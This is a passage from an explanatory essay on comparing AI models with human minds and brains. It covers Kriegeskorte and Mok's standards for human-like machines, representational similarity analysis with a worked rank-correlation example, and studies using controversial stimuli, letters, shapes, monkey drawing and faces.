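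Both sides cite a 2015 study of vision by Ilker Yildirim, Tejas Kulkarni, Winrich Freiwald and Joshua Tenenbaum, who is also a co-author of the target article. Kriegeskorte and Mok use it to support their claim that the brain merges the two kinds of inference, while Lake and colleagues use it as an example of training a neural network to help with inference in a generative model.

The trained networks in the target article go from data to answer in a single pass, whereas Kriegeskorte and Mok say that the brain appears to work in repeated cycles. A single pass is faster but can fail on an image very unlike those in training. Further cycles give the system a chance to detect and correct a bad guess. Kriegeskorte and Mok also still disagreed with the target article about whether to study the mind or the brain first.

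### A larger programme

Kriegeskorte developed the commentary's ideas with Douglas in *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018). They argue that cognitive science, computational neuroscience and AI each have part of what is needed to explain the brain. Cognitive science has models that reason and plan but offers little detail about nerve cells. Neuroscience has detailed accounts of how cells interact, but mostly for simple functions. AI has systems that do complicated things, though not necessarily in the way a brain does.

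Kriegeskorte and Douglas also extend the trade-off from perception to action. An animal that learns by trial and error which actions work needs little computation to choose one, but it learns slowly and an error may kill it. If it builds a model of its surroundings, it can learn from less experience, but working through the possible futures may take too much computation. It can also remember particular episodes and repeat what worked. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that the brain can do all three and appears to combine their advantages, but that nobody has discovered the algorithm it uses.

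Kriegeskorte and Mok do not expect neural-level models to make cognitive-level models unnecessary. They say a cognitive-level model may still be a useful abstraction even when a network can reproduce the mental process.

Kriegeskorte and eight colleagues also founded the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, first held in 2017, to bring these separate research communities together. Tenenbaum was among the invited speakers. In their 2018 paper *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience*, Naselaris, Bassett and colleagues reported considerable enthusiasm but also significant obstacles.

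### What would settle the question about vision

By 2024 Kriegeskorte was more cautious about how the brain combines the two kinds of inference. In 2017 he and Mok stated as fact that the brain "seamlessly merges" them. A 2024 paper by Peters, Kriegeskorte and eleven others, including Tenenbaum and Yildirim, says only that the brain *may* combine their advantages, and describes the brain's algorithm as unknown. The team deliberately included roughly equal numbers of researchers from the discriminative and generative traditions.

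Kriegeskorte and Mok explain that researchers cannot determine the brain's type of inference from its wiring diagram alone. Loops in the wiring do not prove that the brain uses a generative model, because a discriminative network can have loops too. Even if the brain recognised objects in a single sweep, that would not rule out a generative model or prove a discriminative one. A large enough one-way network can in principle reproduce the results of generative inference to any precision, which is also why amortisation can work.

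Peters and colleagues therefore consider many kinds of evidence, including how quickly people recognise things and whether the visual cortex fills in the hidden parts of objects. They also consider aphantasia, the inability to form mental pictures at will. It bears on the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that we perceive whatever objects would have to be there to produce the signals our senses receive. On this view, perceiving is a kind of imagining. People with aphantasia can still recognise what they see, so a defender of the idea has to say that the imagining involved in perception differs from picturing something on purpose.

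Unfamiliar combinations, such as George's example of a blanket made of bananas, probably offer a better test. A generative model that represents shape separately from surface should recognise the blanket, because it can combine any surface with any shape. A discriminative network trained only on ordinary blankets and bananas may well mistake it for a pile of fruit. But a network with enough varied training might also get it right, so a correct answer alone would not show which kind of inference produced it. Researchers would have to control the competing models' training data and compare their mistakes and internal activity with those of people. Peters and colleagues propose a joint programme of this kind, with specially designed images and tasks, explicit models, and experiments on behaviour and the brain.

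## Testing whether a machine thinks like a person

Kriegeskorte and Mok's third task is to test cognitive-level and neural-level models against both behaviour and brain activity. They expected this to matter more as machines improved, because a machine that can do what a person does may not do it in the same way. They set three standards for calling a machine "human-like".

The performance standard, which is the easiest to meet, requires the machine to do the task as well as people do. The behaviour standard also requires it to make the same errors as people on the same items, and to respond slowly where they do. The brain standard requires it to use the same representations and algorithms as the human brain.

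A pocket calculator meets the performance standard for multiplication. It fails the behaviour standard, because people take longer to work out 7 × 8 than 2 × 3 and sometimes answer 54, while the calculator is never wrong. A programmer could make it behave like a person by storing a table of typical human mistakes and delays. It would still fail the brain standard, because people don't make mistakes by looking them up in a table.

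### Why require the brain's algorithm?

Kriegeskorte and Mok argue for the brain standard in one sentence, saying that because humans are biological organisms, human-like cognition should use the representations and algorithms of the human brain. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone. The heart is a biological organ too, but a mechanical pump can do its work. Functionalists, philosophers who define a mental state by its role rather than its material, make a similar claim about thinking. For them, a belief that it is raining is whatever state arises from the sight of rain and leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. A silicon chip could in principle have such a state.

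Kriegeskorte and Mok could accept nearly all of this. They ask for the brain's algorithm, which belongs to Marr's middle level and could also run on a chip. The hard case is a machine that behaves exactly like a person but through different steps. Functionalists disagree about it because some describe mental states in everyday terms such as belief and desire, while others describe them in terms of the individual steps of a computation. Knowing that humans are biological does not help anyone choose between those descriptions.

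A better argument is that Kriegeskorte and Mok want to explain human intelligence, and the brain standard is the right one for that purpose. An account of how people multiply is false if it gets the steps wrong, even if it predicts every answer. The behaviour standard may be enough for an engineer who only wants a machine that people find predictable.

### The same answers and the same mistakes

Language models match or beat people at many tasks, but they fall well short of the behaviour standard. For *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments on common sense from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 language models. The team included Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, three of the target article's four authors. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer, so a model can't do well just by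 answering correctly.

The researchers measured agreement with R², the squared correlation between the models' and people's average answers. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. They also compared one half of the human data with the other to see how consistent people's answers were.

| Type of experiment | Best models against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
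| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models behaved more like people, but they improved much more slowly in this respect than on tests of mathematics and coding. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so later ones may do better. The models also gave almost the same answer each time, whereas people differ from one another. Wu and colleagues did not compare response times, so they tested only part of what Kriegeskorte and Mok asked for.

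Language models look better on one task that psychologists have used for decades. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". They see up to five shapes at a time, which vary in size, colour and form, pick out the wudsy ones, and then find out which choices were right. The rule may be a single feature ("blue"), a combination of features ("blue or small, but not both"), or a comparison with the other shapes ("the only medium-sized one"). People take longer to learn some rules than others, and the mistakes they make along the way give researchers a detailed record to test a model against.

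The best models of human learning on this task had been Bayesian programs that start with logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not". These programs build possible rules from the parts and score them against the examples, much as Bayesian program learning does with pen strokes. Loo and colleagues tested language models without these parts built in, and over four experiments the models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian programs did.

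The language models and the Bayesian programs also made different predictions about which rules a learner would infer. If they had matched, one could have treated the network as a neural-level version of the Bayesian program. Because they differ, Loo and colleagues suggest that the network may be a new theory of human logical concepts. This is plausible, but the models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" while people looked at pictures, and models and people could behave alike without learning by the same steps.

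### When a failure is only on the surface

A mismatch in behaviour can also mislead. In the 2020 article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know objects fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

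Machines and people also work under different constraints. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a vision network may receive an image that is equally sharp all over. The network may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say anything. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to suit each of them. For instance, an experimenter could make people choose from the network's list. The block-tower model had this kind of problem with the form of its answers.

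This reasoning could excuse any failure. To guard against this, Firestone suggests removing the suspected constraint and testing again. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. The vocal tract was therefore not the main problem, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

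### Comparing a model with a brain

To apply the brain standard, researchers have to compare a model's internal activity with a brain's. Kriegeskorte and Mok point out that neurons can't be paired one to one even between two brains of the same species, because the brains have different numbers of neurons and a neuron in one may have no exact match in the other. Pairing each unit of a network with a neuron therefore fails too, and a cognitive-level model has no neurons to pair.

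Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and two colleagues introduced in 2008, compares a brain with a model by how their responses differ between stimuli. The researcher shows someone a set of stimuli, records the pattern of brain activity for each, and calculates how much the patterns differ for each pair of stimuli. The researcher then does the same with the model's patterns and correlates the two lists of differences. Each list has one entry per pair of stimuli, so the lists can be compared even when the numbers of neurons and model units differ. Similarly, one can compare two maps of the same cities by the distances between cities, even if one map is larger or upside down.

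Suppose a researcher shows someone four unfamiliar characters, A to D, which make six pairs. The table ranks the pairs from most alike (1) to most different (6), using invented data. One model compares the strokes needed to draw the characters, and the other compares their pixels.

| Pair | Brain | Stroke model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 3 | 3 | 5 |
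| B and C | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B and D | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C and D | 6 | 6 | 4 |

For n pairs without ties, the rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The stroke model's ranks differ from the brain's by one place on four pairs, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The pixel model's squared differences add up to 22, which gives a correlation of 1 − 132/210, or 0.37, so the stroke model matches this brain much better.

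A real study would need more characters. Four characters make only six pairs, and each character belongs to three of them, so one bad recording would affect half the data. The 26 letters of the alphabet would make 325 pairs. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because recordings are noisy and people differ. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach given that variation.

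### Do visual areas represent strokes?

Kriegeskorte and Mok propose a test of this type for Bayesian program learning. Researchers would use the model to calculate how similar characters are to each other, then check whether high-level visual areas represent the same characters as similar. Nobody appears to have published this exact test, but several studies come close.

Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022), in *General object-based features account for letter perception*, used the method with behaviour instead of brain activity. They asked 222 people to find the odd one out among six letters, such as one "a" among five "b"s. The more alike two letters look, the longer this takes, so the times gave a measure of similarity for every pair. The researchers then compared two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise letters and the other to recognise a thousand types of object.

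The letter network identified 95% of letters correctly, but its last three layers had little or no correlation with people's judgements of similarity. The object network matched people better from the third layer on. The same thing happened in another experiment, where 517 people had to reject letters that were not the target. Extra training on letters did not improve the object network's match with people, and in one comparison made it worse. A network can therefore become very good at a task without becoming more like a person, so engineers may not arrive at human-like representations just by aiming for performance.

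*A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* used brain scans to compare the activity for pairs of letter strings with how alike the strings looked to people. For example, TRAIL looks like TRIAL, though it is closer in meaning to PATH. Of the brain regions tested, only the lateral occipital area, a high-level visual region, matched the similarity that people saw. This makes it a good place to look for the pattern that Kriegeskorte and Mok had in mind, although the comparison did not involve a stroke model.

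Strokes have a neural counterpart in monkeys that draw. For *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (May 2026), Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues trained two macaques to trace figures on a touchscreen. Each monkey developed its own stroke for each simple shape. When the monkeys traced new characters, at least 74% of their strokes matched ones from their own collection, while at most 21% matched the other monkey's.

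The researchers recorded from eight areas of the frontal cortex. In one, the ventral premotor cortex, activity depended on which stroke the monkey was about to make, largely regardless of its size and position. The activity was similar whether the stroke stood alone or formed part of a character. So at least one brain area represents strokes as reusable parts, as Lake and colleagues' model does. But activity there reflected the planned stroke rather than the shape in view, the monkeys were preparing to draw, and the team did not record from the visual areas. The results therefore don't establish that anyone recognises a letter by working out its strokes.

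### Symbols, networks and simple shapes

*A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Kriegeskorte and Mok's full programme, because it tests both types of model against both types of data. The study used 11 four-sided shapes, ranging from a square to a completely irregular figure. One model was a convolutional network. The other listed each shape's exact properties, such as parallel sides and right angles, and counted the properties that two shapes did not share.

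First, 330 people searched for the odd shape among nine, and the researchers combined their speed and accuracy into a measure of similarity. Both models helped explain the results, but the list of properties had 3.6 times as much weight as the network. People might have been using the names of familiar shapes. When the researchers left out shapes such as the square and rectangle, the list's advantage shrank a lot but did not disappear.

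The team also recorded brain activity in adults. The convolutional network explained the early visual response but not later activity in parietal and prefrontal areas. Either the list of properties or larger vision networks could explain this later activity. The brain data are therefore evidence against the smaller network, but they are not enough to choose between symbols and networks in general. A large network may have learned to represent parallel sides and right angles, in which case the list would be a good short description of what the network does. Kriegeskorte and Mok expected cognitive-level models to keep this role.

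### When different models get the same score

A model can also correlate highly with the brain for the wrong reason. Characters that share strokes usually share pixels too. In the invented example, the stroke and pixel rankings correlate at 0.49. Even if the brain followed the stroke ranking perfectly and ignored pixels, the pixel model would score 0.49.

Critics of neural networks as models of vision object that researchers emphasise the networks' similarities to human vision and play down the differences. They also want models that explain vision rather than just predict responses. Kriegeskorte and 14 others replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) that a network is a way of expressing a hypothesis, so the failure of one network does not refute them all.

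That is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon networks because one of them makes strange mistakes. But by the same reasoning, one network's high score doesn't count in favour of networks in general. And if researchers can always replace a failed network with another, they need tests that particular networks can clearly fail. Neuroscientists were still divided in November 2026 over whether large models that predict brain responses would help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*.

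Ordinary tests have become less useful for choosing between networks. Prince, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) write that scores for the match between models and brains "increasingly saturate", meaning they level off and no longer distinguish the models. One remedy is to use each model to design images that should make a monkey's neurons fire by a chosen amount, then show the monkey those images. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity performed differently on this test.

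### Making the models disagree

Kriegeskorte's own solution is to choose stimuli on which the models disagree. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte use a program that starts with random noise and gradually changes the image until two networks confidently classify it differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. People then say what they see, and because their answers can't match both classifications, they count against at least one of the networks.

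This works so well because an answer is stronger evidence when the models disagree about how likely it is. Suppose two models seem equally likely to be right. If both predict that 99% of people will call an ordinary digit a 3, a person who calls it a 3 gives no evidence about which model is better. But if one model predicts that 95% of people will call a controversial image a 3 and the other predicts 5%, a single answer of "3" shifts the odds from 1:1 to 19:1 in favour of the first model.

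In August 2026 Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte reviewed this approach in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) says the review connects it to Bayesian optimal experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments that should teach the most. In the Zuckerman Institute's interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte said that purely discriminative networks could not explain how people judged the ambiguous digits, and that he now thinks generative computations matter for perceiving as well as for imagining. This supports what he and Mok wrote in 2017, at least for handwritten digits.

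The evidence from faces is more mixed. *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks that shared a basic design but had trained on different tasks. One had learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, texture, pose and lighting that produced a picture of a face. Others had learned to identify faces, name objects or reconstruct images. In the study, 864 people arranged pairs of faces, six pairs at a time, by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The researchers then calculated the same kind of rank correlation as in the character example.

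With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network did significantly better than any other. With controversial faces, four of the networks clearly beat the other two. When the faces also varied in pose, the inverse-rendering network was one of the best two, which fits the idea that people perceive a face by inferring what produced the image. But with photorealistic faces, the two best networks were discriminative ones trained on real photographs, one to identify faces and the other to name objects.

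Controversial stimuli can look very odd, so people may process them differently from ordinary images. The results with photograph-like faces partly answer this objection, because the face-identification network came first even when those faces were chosen at random. The change of winner is harder to dismiss. The inverse-rendering network had trained only on computer-generated faces, so its poorer result on realistic ones may reflect its training images rather than its learning method.

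A model can outperform the other networks and still be wrong. All six networks fell short of the noise ceiling on the frontal faces, and they fell further short on the controversial faces. Kriegeskorte says this is the usual outcome and that "all our current models are wrong", though some are clearly less wrong than others.
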